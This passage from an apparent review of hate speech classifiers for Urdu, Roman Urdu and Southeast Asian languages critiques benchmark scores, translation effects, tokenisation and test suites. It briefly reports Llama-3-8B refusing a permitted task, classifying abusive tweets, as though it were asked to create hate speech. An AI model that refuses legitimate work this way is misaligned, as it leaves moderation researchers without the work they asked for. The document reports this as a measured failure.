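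The joint set gives another reason to doubt that pre-training data explains the gap. XLM-R scored 0.84 on this set, about a third of which is Urdu. If it had classified only 36% of the Urdu tweets correctly, it would have needed more than 100% on the others. Even with 53% in Urdu, which a model would get by giving every tweet the same label, it would have needed about 98% in English and Spanish, where it scored 0.82 and 0.81 on the separate sets. So XLM-R, with the same pre-training, seems to have classified Urdu reasonably well in the joint run. But English-only BERT also scored 0.84 on the joint set, which is hard to believe of a model pre-trained on almost no Urdu, so the joint scores may also contain errors.

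### Same encoder, different Urdu scores

Usman and four of his co-authors published a journal version a few weeks later, *A Large Language Model-Based Approach for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2025). It uses the same 10,193 tweets, but the encoders' Urdu scores are much higher.

| Model | Urdu, preprint | Urdu, journal version |
|---|---|---|
| SVM on word counts | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| BERT | 0.50 | 0.71 |
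| RoBERTa | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| ELECTRA | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| XLM-R | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.81 |

XLM-R's pre-training data did not change in those weeks, so the earlier score of 0.36 cannot have reflected how much Urdu it contained. The new scores are plausible, and they are a fairer test of the explanation. XLM-R is essentially RoBERTa's design pre-trained on 100 languages, and it beat the English-only RoBERTa by one point, which is within the margin of error. Taken at face value, this means that pre-training on Urdu barely helped on this task. But the settings listed for the encoders give mBERT as the pre-trained model for BERT, mBERT and XLM-R. If that is not a mistake, the rows do not compare the models named in their labels.

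The LLM scores have a similar problem. The preprint credits the best Urdu result to Qwen, but the journal version credits it to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The journal version's per-class precision and recall for GPT-3.5 Turbo match, to two decimals, the values calculated from the preprint's counts for Qwen, so one of the two attributions is probably wrong.

Other studies report quite different Urdu scores for XLM-R. In *UA-HSD-2025*, Ahmad, Waqas and colleagues (2025) merged 2,167 Urdu tweets with 3,073 Arabic ones that they had translated into Urdu, and XLM-R scored 0.99 on hateful versus not hateful. A decision tree working from word counts scored 0.95 on the same data, so a few words must be enough to classify most of those tweets. *Detecting Hope Across Languages* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.78 for XLM-R and 0.74 for logistic regression, another simple classifier, on Urdu hope speech (supportive or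 optimistic posts). XLM-R's pre-training was the same throughout, while its Urdu scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.99. Differences in the task, the data and the training run can therefore change scores by much more than the six points that Usman and colleagues set out to explain.

### An Urdu test set that is mostly translated

The Urdu set contains 3,197 tweets written in Urdu and 6,996 that Google Translate produced from English and Spanish, so 69% of it is translated. The published counts of right and wrong answers in Urdu add up to 2,039. That is a fifth of all 10,193 tweets, whereas a fifth of the original Urdu tweets would be about 640, so the test tweets come from the merged set.

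An average over translated and original tweets is a poor measure of how well a classifier handles tweets that Urdu speakers write. A classifier that was right on 86% of the translations and 70% of the original Urdu tweets would be right on 81% overall, and so would one that was right on 77% of the translations and 90% of the originals. The first would be much less accurate on original Urdu tweets than its overall score suggests, and the second would be more accurate on them than GPT-3.5 Turbo was on the English set. Publishing separate scores for the original tweets would have shown how accurate the classifiers were on them.

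Translations also differ from original tweets in ways that matter for a test of pre-training coverage. Google Translate produces mostly standard Urdu in Perso-Arabic script, the kind of Urdu most common in XLM-R's pre-training data. It can also soften insults. Usman and colleagues found a strong Spanish insult translated into English as "jerk", but the tweet kept its hateful label, so a classifier had to label a mild sentence hateful to be scored as correct.

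The English and Spanish sets have the same weakness, because 62% of the English tweets and 69% of the Spanish tweets are translations. But all three sets contain the same tweets, so differences in topic or in the amount of hate cannot explain the gap. The remaining possible explanations are translation, the language itself and the models.

The SVM, which has no pre-training, scored 0.82 in English and 0.77 in Urdu. The gap is five points, compared with six for the best LLMs. The LLM gap may have a different cause, but most of it would exist even if pre-training made no difference between the languages. The SVM may do worse in Urdu partly because of vocabulary. The journal version counts 36,361 distinct words in the Urdu set and 29,176 in the English one, so the classifier has fewer examples of the average Urdu word to learn from.

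### Errors that code-mixing may or may not explain

Usman and colleagues also examined misclassified tweets. They report that about 7% of the Urdu errors involved mixed Urdu and English, as in "Yeh banda totally kutta hai" ("This guy is totally a dog"), where the model did not recognize *kutta* as an insult. They attribute another 15% to Urdu slang written in Latin letters.

The error totals behind these percentages are inconsistent. In the text, Qwen has 143 errors in Urdu, an error rate of 7%. The matrix shows 159 harmless tweets flagged and 228 hateful ones missed, a total of 387 errors, or 19%. Only the 19% is consistent with a macro-F1 of 0.81. In English, the researchers describe 102 tweets as about 5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors, but 102 is 5% of the whole test set and 38% of the errors in the matrix. So the 7% for code-mixing could mean 27 Urdu tweets, if it is a share of the errors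 in the matrix, or as many as 143, if it is a share of the test set. The 15% seems to be for models built on FastText and GloVe, two older kinds of word representation, not for Qwen.

The matrix's hateful and harmless columns may be swapped. A random fifth of the data should have about 970 hateful tweets and 1,069 harmless ones, but the matrix has 1,088 in the hateful column. If the columns are swapped, the 228 tweets counted as missed hate speech are harmless tweets that the classifier flagged as hateful.

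Correct totals would still not show that code-mixing lowers the Urdu score. If 7% of all the test tweets were code-mixed, one would expect them to account for 7% of the errors even if code-mixing made no difference. The researchers would need to compare the error rate on code-mixed tweets with the rate on the rest, and they would need enough code-mixed tweets to measure it. But the journal version describes its Urdu data as Perso-Arabic script and performance on code-mixed text as untested.

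### Other weak points

In the preprint, the researchers trained the encoders and simpler models on 80% of the tweets, but write that they trained the LLMs on the entire dataset. If so, the LLMs' training data included the test tweets and their labels, and their four-point lead over the SVM in Urdu may partly reflect memorization. Elsewhere in the preprint, the researchers describe the LLMs as few-shot, which would not require such training. In the journal version, they report using the same 80–20 split for every model.

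Usman and colleagues also removed stop words (common words such as "is") and all words under three characters, then cut the remaining words down to their stems. This can help a classifier that counts words, but an encoder learned from complete sentences, and the discarded words can change the meaning. The Urdu word *na*, "not", has two letters in Urdu script and would disappear. *Analysis of the Evolution of Advanced Transformer-Based Language Models* (2023) reports that BERT lost two F1 points on English film reviews after similar cleaning. Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *Is text preprocessing still worth the time?*, found differences of up to 25% between the best and worst cleaning methods for the same model and data. But Usman and colleagues cleaned all three languages this way, and the encoders still scored at least 0.80 in English and Spanish, so cleaning alone is unlikely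 to have caused the Urdu collapse.

### What a sound comparison would need

The study is decent evidence that the classifiers did worse on the Urdu version of these tweets than on the English version, by roughly six points for the best models. It also shows that counting words is a strong baseline on this data. It cannot show how much of the gap comes from pre-training, because the researchers never varied pre-training while holding everything else constant.

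Comparing languages first requires a test set of posts that people wrote in each one. For Urdu, the organisers of a 2021 competition released 3,500 tweets labelled abusive or not, 2,400 of them for training. *Overview of Abusive and Threatening Language Detection in Urdu at FIRE 2021* (2022) reports that a system based on mBERT did best. *Abusive and Threatening Language Detection in Urdu* (Das, Banerjee and Saha, 2021) describes that system, which had an F1 of 0.88 on abuse after earlier training on abusive Arabic. Its F1 on threats was only 0.54, despite more labelled tweets. Both tasks used the same encoder, with the same pre-training coverage of Urdu, so the difference must come from something else, such as how rare threats were or how hard they were to recognise.

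The training also has to be sound, and *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* (Malik, 2026) is a better example. Its data are 7,604 comments from Urdu Facebook pages, half of them offensive, and every classifier was trained and tested on the same split. Malik kept stop words for the encoders, tried several learning rates and gave confidence intervals. Four encoders with Urdu in their pre-training scored between 0.82 and 0.87, while the best of twelve simpler combinations scored 0.81. The top encoder beat the best simpler method by 5.5 points, about three times the margin of error, but the top two encoders differed by only about two comments out of 1,521.

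Malik's results suggest that encoders can do well in Urdu when the training works, but they don't measure a language gap because there is no matching English experiment. The scores may also be somewhat high, because Malik reports the best test score from several settings and an analysis of the predictions found that they relied on political vocabulary from the source pages as well as slurs. Three new annotators relabelled the comments and changed 6.6% of the labels, even though the original annotators had agreed very well. Label errors on that scale could matter as much as a six-point gap if they were more common in one language than in another.

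To isolate the effect of pre-training data, researchers would have to fine-tune encoders that differ only in how much Urdu text they were pre-trained on. They would use the same native Urdu posts and several random seeds for each encoder, and report a baseline that always predicts the same label. They would then repeat the experiment in English with matched labelling rules and the same number of labelled posts. If the extra Urdu text raised the Urdu scores and narrowed the gap with English, they could say how many points it added.

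## Urdu in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with English

A classifier may do worse on Urdu posts than on English ones because the posts themselves are harder to classify or because the language is harder for it. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt and colleagues tried to hold the posts constant by giving each LLM the same post twice, once as originally written and once in English translation, and counting how often the label changed.

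### The same post in Urdu and in English

The five LLMs were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each was told to translate about 4,500 posts into English and not to soften them, and labelled both versions as hateful, offensive or normal. Instability is the share of posts whose label differed between the versions. The "Missed-in-Urdu" rate is the share of posts that a model labelled hateful or offensive in English but normal in the original.

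| Model | Instability | Missed-in-Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The larger closed models changed their label on about one post in six, and the small open ones on more than one in four. Both rates are shares of all posts, including harmless ones, so the share of harmful posts that the models missed is higher than the figures in the last column.

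Each model translated the posts it had missed and then recognised the insults in English, so it evidently understood the Urdu well enough to translate them. Kara-Isitt and colleagues conclude that the models understand the Urdu but apply their safety training to it less reliably. That may be true of some posts, but labels can change for other reasons too.

### What a changed label can mean

Neither measure counts posts that a model mislabels the same way in both languages, so a model that called every post normal would score a perfect 0% on both. Such errors seem to be common, because all five models labelled 1,216 posts normal that annotators had labelled hateful, more than a fifth of the posts in the study. GPT-4o's Missed-in-Urdu rate comes to about 110 posts, so it must have labelled most of those 1,216 normal in English as well. Some of the annotators' labels are probably wrong. In the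 pilot, for example, a post defending a religious minority was labelled hateful. But nobody has reviewed the 1,216 posts, and they could be a much bigger problem than the posts that models miss only in Urdu.

The Missed-in-Urdu rate also counts changes in only one direction, where a model flags a post in English but passes it in Urdu. These posts account for 2.4 of GPT-4o's 18.0 points of instability. The other 15.6 are posts that moved between hateful and offensive, or that GPT-4o flagged in Urdu and passed in English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues don't report how many there were of each, but they do report that the two small models moved many posts from hateful or offensive in Urdu to normal in English. If that happened as often as the reverse, the models would be inconsistent across languages but no more lenient in Urdu.

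The choice of translator affected the labels about as much as the choice of language. The researchers repeated the test on 125 posts with the three closed models, using Google Translate and NLLB-200, an open translation model. Instability was 9.6% to 14.4% with the models' own translations, 12.0% to 15.2% with Google's and 19.2% to 24.8% with NLLB's. The same model also gave Google's and NLLB's translations of the same post different labels in 13.6% to 23.2% of cases, so rewording a post within English changed the label at least as often as replacing the Urdu with Google's English. With only 125 posts, most of these rates have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

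The study's control is 1,000 English posts, which score 0% on both measures by construction, so they test only whether the software worked. Translating those posts into German and back would have shown how often labels change for reasons unrelated to Urdu.

The models are also out of date. Hosting companies withdrew both small ones before the researchers could include them in the translator check, and stronger models have since replaced the other three. The larger models were roughly half as inconsistent as the small ones, so current models would probably do better, but the study gives no way to estimate by how much.

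### Romanisation, borrowing and code-mixing

Kara-Isitt and colleagues describe their five non-English datasets as Urdu-script, but two of them, with 41% of the posts, are in Latin letters. Khan, Shahzad and Malik (2021), in *Hate-Speech Detection in Roman-Urdu*, say one reason so many people type this way is that Urdu has 40 letters and an English keyboard has 26.

Romanisation, borrowing and code-mixing often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. *Hate Speech Classification in Roman Urdu* (Zubair, 2025) gives an example of a harsh but harmless comment, "Is mobile ki battery bohat bekaar hai" ("The battery of this mobile is terrible"). The table shows that comment and three variants.

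| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Urdu script | اس موبائل کی بیٹری بہت بیکار ہے |
| Romanised | Is mobile ki battery bohat bekaar hai |
| Code-mixed, Latin letters | Is mobile ki battery totally useless hai |
| Code-mixed, two scripts | اس موبائل کی battery totally useless ہے |

Romanisation changes only the letters. Borrowing adds a foreign word to the language. *Mobile* and *battery* are in every row because Urdu speakers use these words whether or not they know English. Code-mixing switches into English for something that Urdu has ordinary words for, here *totally useless*. The line between borrowing and code-mixing is not sharp, so any count of code-mixed errors, like the one by Usman and colleagues, depends on where the researchers draw it. A program that searched the romanised sentence for English words would find three in seven. Two of them are borrowed, but the third is the Urdu word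 *is*, which means "this".

Many Roman Urdu words are spelled like English words with different meanings. A harmless tweet in Rizwan, Shakeel and Karim (2020), *Hate-Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Roman Urdu*, contains *me* for "in" and *or* for "and". Romanisation can also merge words that Urdu script keeps apart. Zubair gives the example of *badal*, which can mean "change" or "cloud". But Urdu script usually omits short vowels, which Latin letters preserve, so neither script is harder in every respect.

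All five models in the Missed-in-Urdu study were most consistent on the two datasets in Latin letters. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that this is because Roman Urdu shares more words and tokens with English. A post that is already half English also changes less in translation. But the Latin-letter datasets contain different posts from the Urdu-script ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of script. The researchers describe one Latin-letter dataset, HS-RU-20, as a transliteration of Urdu-script originals, but Khan and colleagues, who built it, selected tweets that people had typed in Latin letters. The other is a corpus of emotions whose labels the researchers converted into harm labels. Since the Latin-letter posts lowered the average instability, the instability on Urdu-script posts must be higher than the averages in the results table.

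Researchers have no hate speech dataset for the last row of the table, Urdu script mixed with English. According to Kara-Isitt and colleagues, Pakistani users often write this way about digital or modern subjects, using English words such as "meeting" and "attend" in an Urdu sentence. Without labelled posts like these, nobody can measure how often a classifier fails on them. The emotion corpus was the closest substitute the researchers found, but its mixed text is all in Latin letters.

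PURUTT, a corpus of 72,771 social media comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, would make a clean comparison of the two scripts easier because it exists in both Urdu script and Latin letters. Researchers could give a classifier the same comments in each script and compare the scores. Zubair's thesis on Roman Urdu used only the Latin-letter version, and the corpus is available only on request.

### One insult, several spellings

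Roman Urdu has no standard spelling. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) gives the example of the word for "what", which can be written *kia*, *kya* or *keeya*. In the text messages collected for *Analysing Emergent Users' Text Messages Data and Exploring its Benefits* (2018), most words with more than one spelling had two, but some had as many as 20. Even the same person may spell a word differently from one message to the next.

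Each spelling gives the model different tokens. mBERT's tokenizer, for example, works through an unfamiliar word from left to right and takes the longest matching string in its vocabulary at each step. Suppose the vocabulary contains *be*, *wa*, *ko*, *q*, *oof*, *of* and *uf*. Three spellings of the Urdu word for "fool", a mild insult, would then split as follows.

| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
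| bewaqoof | be + wa + q + oof |
| bewakoof | be + wa + ko + of |
| bewaquf | be + wa + q + uf |

This vocabulary is invented, but real tokenizers of this type split rare words by the same rule. The three spellings have only *be* and *wa* in common, and these also occur in harmless words. If a classifier has learned from labelled posts that the first sequence is an insult, it must still recognise the other two from context or from labelled posts that contain them.

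One remedy is lexical normalisation, which replaces every variant of a word with a single standard form before classification. *A Clustering Framework for Lexical Normalization of Roman Urdu* (2020) explains that the main difficulty is the lack of a standard word list for Roman Urdu, without which a program cannot tell whether an unfamiliar string is a new word or a new spelling of an old one. Grouping similar strings helps, but too much grouping would merge different words. Zubair reports that Bilal and colleagues trained a classifier on a Roman Urdu hate speech dataset and found that normalisation made it more robust on data from other sources.

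### Why LLMs lose accuracy in Urdu

An LLM that classifies posts from a prompt has to understand both the post and the instruction, and it learned most of what it knows about either from English. The amount of Urdu in pre-training seems to matter. *Benchmarking Pre-trained Large Language Models’ Potential Across Urdu NLP tasks* (Tahir, Shams and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 with three open models on 14 tasks without giving them examples. Models with more Urdu in their training data often did better than larger models with less.

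After pre-training, developers train an LLM to follow instructions, again mostly in English. In *Prompt-driven Detection of Offensive Urdu Language using Large Language Models*, Maab, Haider and Yamagishi (2026) tested how much the language of the instruction matters. They asked LLMs to classify the same Roman Urdu tweets as abusive or not abusive, using prompts written in English, Roman Urdu and Urdu script. Each prompt included four labelled examples. The table lists F1 scores.

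| Model | English prompt | Roman Urdu prompt | Urdu-script prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Lughaat-1.0-8B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

English prompts worked best for every model, and by a wide margin for Llama-3-8B. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the labels. Urdu has no single term for "not abusive", so the researchers used words meaning "ethical" and "non-ethical", which changes the question. Qwen-2 could not process the Urdu-script prompts, though its developers list Urdu among its supported languages.

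Safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, caused a different problem. When Maab and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to sort the tweets into five categories without examples, its F1 was 0.53 with an English prompt, 0.21 with a Roman Urdu prompt and 0.15 with an Urdu-script prompt. The model often refused the Urdu and Roman Urdu prompts, replying that it could not create content that promotes hate speech. It had apparently detected the abuse but missed the request to classify it. A stricter instruction reduced the refusals, but many answers were still unusable or wrong.

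Urdu words also tend to split into more tokens in LLMs, as they do in encoders. Many LLM tokenizers start from bytes and merge the sequences that occur most often in the training text. In Urdu script, *bekaar* has five letters of two bytes each, so it would become ten tokens if the tokenizer had learned no Urdu merges, whereas a common English word like "useless" is often a single token. Modern tokenizers have learned some Urdu merges, so the actual difference is smaller. Maab and colleagues argue that the fragments are harder for a model to combine into a meaning. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because their experiments did not vary the tokenizer.

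With English prompts and four examples, LLMs mostly did no worse on Urdu-script posts than on Roman Urdu ones, which suggests that Urdu script is not the main obstacle. GPT-4 scored 0.89 on a set of Urdu-script posts and 0.86 on Roman Urdu comments from YouTube, and Llama-3-70B scored 0.79 and 0.75. The posts differ, so these scores cannot show that Urdu script is easier, but GPT-4's scores differed more between the two Roman Urdu sets than between the Urdu-script posts and the YouTube comments.

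The results for the fine-tuned encoders in the same study fit the coverage explanation better. BERT scored 0.93 on the YouTube comments and 0.78 on the Urdu-script posts, while XLM-R, which was pre-trained on far more Urdu script, scored 0.90 and 0.84.

Further training on Urdu text did not always help. With four examples, Lughaat-1.0-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further on Urdu script, scored 0.55 on the Urdu-script posts, while the ordinary Llama-3-8B scored 0.69. Lughaat is poorly documented, and the extra training may have weakened its ability to follow instructions. It did better than Llama-3-8B, 0.50 against 0.15, when the five-category prompt was in Urdu script and contained no examples.

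### Pre-training and labelled data in Roman Urdu

The clearest evidence that pre-training on the right kind of text matters comes from a 2020 study by Rizwan and colleagues. They built RUHSOLD, a dataset of 10,012 Roman Urdu tweets, by searching Twitter for common words and for terms from their own list of 621 hateful words. Three annotators labelled each tweet as normal or as one of four kinds of abuse, including religious hate and sexism. The researchers also trained word representations, called RomUrEm, on about 4.8 million other Roman Urdu tweets they had collected, both random and hateful. They then compared RomUrEm with larger general-purpose models on separating normal from abusive tweets, first with the pre-trained parameters fixed and then after fine-tuning them on about 7,200 labelled tweets.

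| Model | Macro-F1, parameters fixed | Macro-F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| RomUrEm | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| ELMo | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| XLM-R | 0.35 | 0.85 |

With its parameters fixed, XLM-R scored 0.35, the same as a classifier that calls every tweet normal, while a much simpler model that had learned from relevant tweets did well. Fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled tweets removed the difference. An ensemble of simpler classifiers, including an SVM, scored 0.90, as high as the best neural model. The methods differed more on the harder task of telling all five labels apart, where the same ensemble scored 0.67 and the researchers' best model, built on BERT, scored 0.75.

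Maab and colleagues later retrained the RomUrEm classifier with the same architecture but without the representations from the 4.8 million tweets. Its F1 on normal versus abusive tweets was 0.61, compared with the 0.89 Rizwan and colleagues had reported. On the five-label task, it fell from 0.64 to 0.51. The two teams' training runs may have differed in other ways, but when Maab and colleagues retrained the BERT version, its F1 on normal versus abusive tweets was within a point of the original. The pre-training therefore probably accounts for most of the drop. It taught the model about tweets and abuse as well as Roman Urdu, so not all of the 28 points are due to the language.

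A much larger experiment than the one on RUHSOLD uses PURUTT, in which 18% of the comments are toxic. Zubair, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, adapted several models with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow trainable matrices to it:

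W′ = W + (α/r)·BA,

where r is the width of the narrow matrices and α scales the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, as in this study, B and A together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The researchers trained about 7 million parameters in all.

| Model | Macro-F1, no training on the task | Macro-F1, after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.94 |
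| Llama-3-8B | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| mBERT | 0.15 | 0.82 |

The scores after LoRA are high, but the left-hand column exaggerates the gain. A classifier that flagged every comment would score 0.15, the same as mBERT, and one that flagged nothing would score 0.45. Zubair and colleagues describe feeding each comment to the model and taking the most probable class, and they mention no prompt. If they added a new output layer, its parameters were random before training, so the scores from that stage are poor evidence of what the models knew of Roman Urdu. Llama-3-8B scored 0.65 on RUHSOLD with a plain English prompt and no examples, which suggests that it knew much more than a score of 0.21 implies. The table omits Falcon-7B and DeepSeek-R1 because their scores after LoRA are inconsistent. Falcon's, for example, is 0.75 in one place and 0.92 in another.

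A second paper on the same corpus, *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Zubair, Asif and colleagues, 2026), tested prompting. GPT-3.5 scored a macro-F1 of 0.67 without examples and 0.86 with ten labelled comments in the prompt. The abstract instead reports that Mistral-7B improved from 0.56 to 0.67 with examples, but the results include no run of Mistral with examples. The 0.56 is Mistral's score from the LoRA paper, and the 0.67 is GPT-3.5's score without examples.

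The published accuracy and average recall imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 95% of the toxic comments and 33% of the harmless ones without examples, and roughly 88% and 8% with ten examples. So it already recognised nearly all the abuse in Roman Urdu, but it was stricter about rudeness than these annotators were. More Urdu pre-training might not have fixed that.

The scores with examples are slightly too high. GPT-3.5 labels the corpus in batches of 100 comments, and the ten examples come from the batch it is about to label, so the prompt contains the correct labels for ten of the 100 comments. If GPT-3.5 got all ten right, its accuracy on the other 90 would still be 90%, compared with the reported 91%. The effect on toxic comments is larger, because a typical batch has only 18 and five of them are in the prompt. Recall on the other toxic comments would be about 84%.

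Labelled data made a larger difference for mBERT. It reached at most 0.69 with 128 labelled comments and a technique that trains part of the prompt, compared with 0.82 using LoRA on about 44,000 comments. This comparison is only rough because the training methods also differed.

### Adding code-mixed text to training

Researchers could measure how much code-mixing lowers accuracy by comparing a model pre-trained on code-mixed text with one that had not seen any. The closest experiment is in Hindi, which is very similar to Urdu in everyday speech. *On Importance of Code-Mixed Embeddings for Hate Speech Identification* (Jagdale, Khade and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary BERT models with HingBERT models, which the researchers' own lab, L3Cube in Pune, had pre-trained on 52.9 million Hindi-English sentences from Twitter. The HingBERT models did better on two datasets of code-mixed hate speech,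 but the paper gives the scores only as bar charts, so the size of the gain is less clear than its direction. HingBERT's pre-training text was also in the style of tweets and largely in Latin letters, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the mixing itself.

Adding labelled posts that are not code-mixed can help too. *Improving code-mixed hate detection by native sample mixing* (2024) added Hindi and English hate speech samples to code-mixed Hindi-English training posts, which raised the F1 of the best model, based on the encoder MuRIL, by 0.11. Models trained only on the unmixed samples reached 0.60 on code-mixed posts, close to the 0.63 from combining both kinds. Hindi samples alone were more useful than English ones (0.60 against 0.54). If the same is true of Urdu, labelled posts in plain Urdu would be a reasonable substitute where code-mixed ones are missing, and more useful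 than another English dataset.

Some results reported for code-mixed Urdu come from models fine-tuned and tested on English translations. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with QLoRA for Offensive Language Detection*, Hussain, Qasim and colleagues (2025) collected 46,026 Roman Urdu-English comments, mostly from Facebook, and translated them all into English with Google Translate before training. Llama-3-8B scored an F1 of 0.91 on the translations. The researchers acknowledge that this result applies to translated text and that translation removes the code-mixing.

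Pre-training an Urdu equivalent of HingBERT would require much more text than researchers have gathered. *Bilingual Language Modeling, A transfer learning technique for Roman Urdu* (2021) introduced a Twitter corpus of 3 million sentences and 54 million tokens, about a twentieth the size of the Hindi-English one. The paper also describes converting Urdu-script collections into Latin letters with a transliteration program. This adds Roman Urdu text with little effort, but a program probably spells each word in only one or two ways, so many of the spellings in the posts a model has to classify would still be missing from its training text.

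## HateCheck in many languages: the same tests, different failures

The Urdu results are hard to compare with one another because each dataset contains different posts. Functional tests avoid part of this problem. Researchers write short statements, each testing one ability, and give every classifier the same list. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the examples "I hate women", which a classifier should label hateful, and "I hate pizza", which it should label harmless. A classifier that merely reacts to the word "hate" labels both hateful.

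Some of the harmless look-alikes use a swear word for emphasis, some negate a hateful statement, and some quote hate in order to condemn it, such as "Saying that you hate [group] shows how misguided you are." Each kind gets its own score, so a weakness on one kind isn't hidden in an average. The first suite, HateCheck (2021), had 29 tests in English. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four systems tested in that paper handled harmless profanity almost perfectly, but they got only about 18% to 40% of the cases with reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of a group use about themselves) right.

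### Ten languages, one classifier

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ten more languages. One native-speaking expert per language adapted the English cases, changing idioms, slurs and targeted groups where a literal translation would have sounded wrong. The suite has 36,582 cases, about 70% of them hateful. Most cases come from templates, which are sentences with a gap for the name of a group.

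The researchers tested a version of XLM-R that was further pre-trained on 198 million tweets. They fine-tuned it on hate speech data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, so it had no labelled examples in the other seven languages.

| Language | F1, hateful | F1, harmless | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 0.818 | 0.611 | 0.715 |
| Italian (labelled data) | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.696 |
| Spanish (labelled data) | 0.799 | 0.591 | 0.695 |
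| German | 0.826 | 0.552 | 0.689 |
| Portuguese (labelled data) | 0.835 | 0.534 | 0.685 |
| French | 0.826 | 0.526 | 0.676 |
| Dutch | 0.801 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Polish | 0.761 | 0.564 | 0.662 |
| Arabic | 0.791 | 0.398 | 0.594 |
| Hindi | 0.785 | 0.377 | 0.581 |

The scores in the left-hand column are not very informative because 70% of the cases are hateful. A classifier that flagged everything would score about 0.82 on the hateful class, higher than this one scored in seven of the ten languages. The languages differ mainly in how often the classifier flagged harmless statements. It correctly classified only 40% of positive statements about protected groups in Hindi, compared with 81% in Italian. Accuracy on negated hate was low in every language, from 10% in Hindi to 44% in Mandarin. In Arabic, the classifier correctly classified fewer than one in ten denouncements that referred directly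 to hate.

The usual test, which uses posts from the same dataset as the training posts, would not have revealed this. The classifier scored 0.847 on that test in Spanish, about 15 points more than on the functional tests. It also caught only 43% of Spanish hate expressed with slurs, despite its Spanish training.

Röttger and colleagues suggest that Mandarin did well partly because XLM-R's pre-training text has more Mandarin than Arabic or Hindi. Arabic is not scarce in that text, but the Arabic test cases are in Egyptian Arabic and the Hindi ones are in Latin letters, and both are probably much rarer online than the standard written forms. If so, the model had too little of the right kind of text, which counts of documents per language do not show. The model may also have done worse on Hindi and Arabic because they are less similar to the three languages with labelled posts. The experiment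 cannot separate the two explanations.

Newer systems make different mistakes on the same cases. The XLM-R classifier caught 85% of the implicit hate (statements that demean a group without slurs or open insults) in Hindi, but it also flagged a lot of harmless Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues, who work for or advise a company that builds moderation software, found the reverse in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. It missed 77% of the implicit hate in Hindi and flagged 20% of the harmless look-alikes, its lowest rate in any language. Judged only by wrongly flagged posts, Qwen3Guard would seem to work best for Hindi speakers.

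### Building SEAHateCheck

The languages in Multilingual HateCheck are all fairly widely used online. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) is a test suite for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. It follows SGHateCheck, which an overlapping team built in 2024 for the languages of Singapore: Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish (a local variety of English).

The team started with 655 English templates covering 22 tests. LLMs drafted translations, and two native speakers per language chose, edited or replaced them. For Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, the team first translated one template per test, checked with local experts that it made sense in the country, and used the approved translations as examples for the LLMs in later rounds. Local experts also read national legislation to decide which protected groups the tests should cover. For example, the Philippine and Vietnamese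 lists include people living with HIV, and the Thai list includes vulnerable workers.

Filling the gaps in the templates with group names and slurs produced more than 30,000 cases. Native speakers checked 16,415 of these, with three annotators labelling each case as hateful, harmless or nonsensical. Cases stayed in the dataset only if all three annotators chose the intended label and nobody flagged the case as unnatural or unclear without context. That left 13,579 cases, or 83% of those checked.

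The team also had an LLM write 19,802 looser, more colloquial cases. The annotators checked only 400 of these, 100 per language, and 72% passed. The generated cases often did not test the ability they were meant to test. The team also generated cases for the SGHateCheck languages, but the published scores on those contain an error, since all twelve models have identical scores in Malay and Mandarin before fine-tuning. The results below are for the template cases.

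### Scores in four languages

Ng and colleagues tested twelve LLMs with a prompt that defined hate speech, listed the protected groups and asked for a one-word label. Nine are open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. All twelve date from 2024 or January 2025, and much stronger models now exist. The table gives their F1 scores, which are consistent with macro-F1.

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
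|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.802 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.765 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.804 | 0.773 | 0.766 | 0.831 |
| SEA-LION (from Gemma) | 0.788 | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.819 |
| DeepSeek | 0.745 | 0.660 | 0.670 | 0.773 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.739 | 0.618 | 0.729 | 0.772 |
| SEA-LION (from Llama) | 0.721 | 0.584 | 0.705 | 0.744 |
| SeaLLM 7B | 0.703 | 0.569 | 0.705 | 0.743 |
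| Pangea 7B | 0.683 | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.739 |
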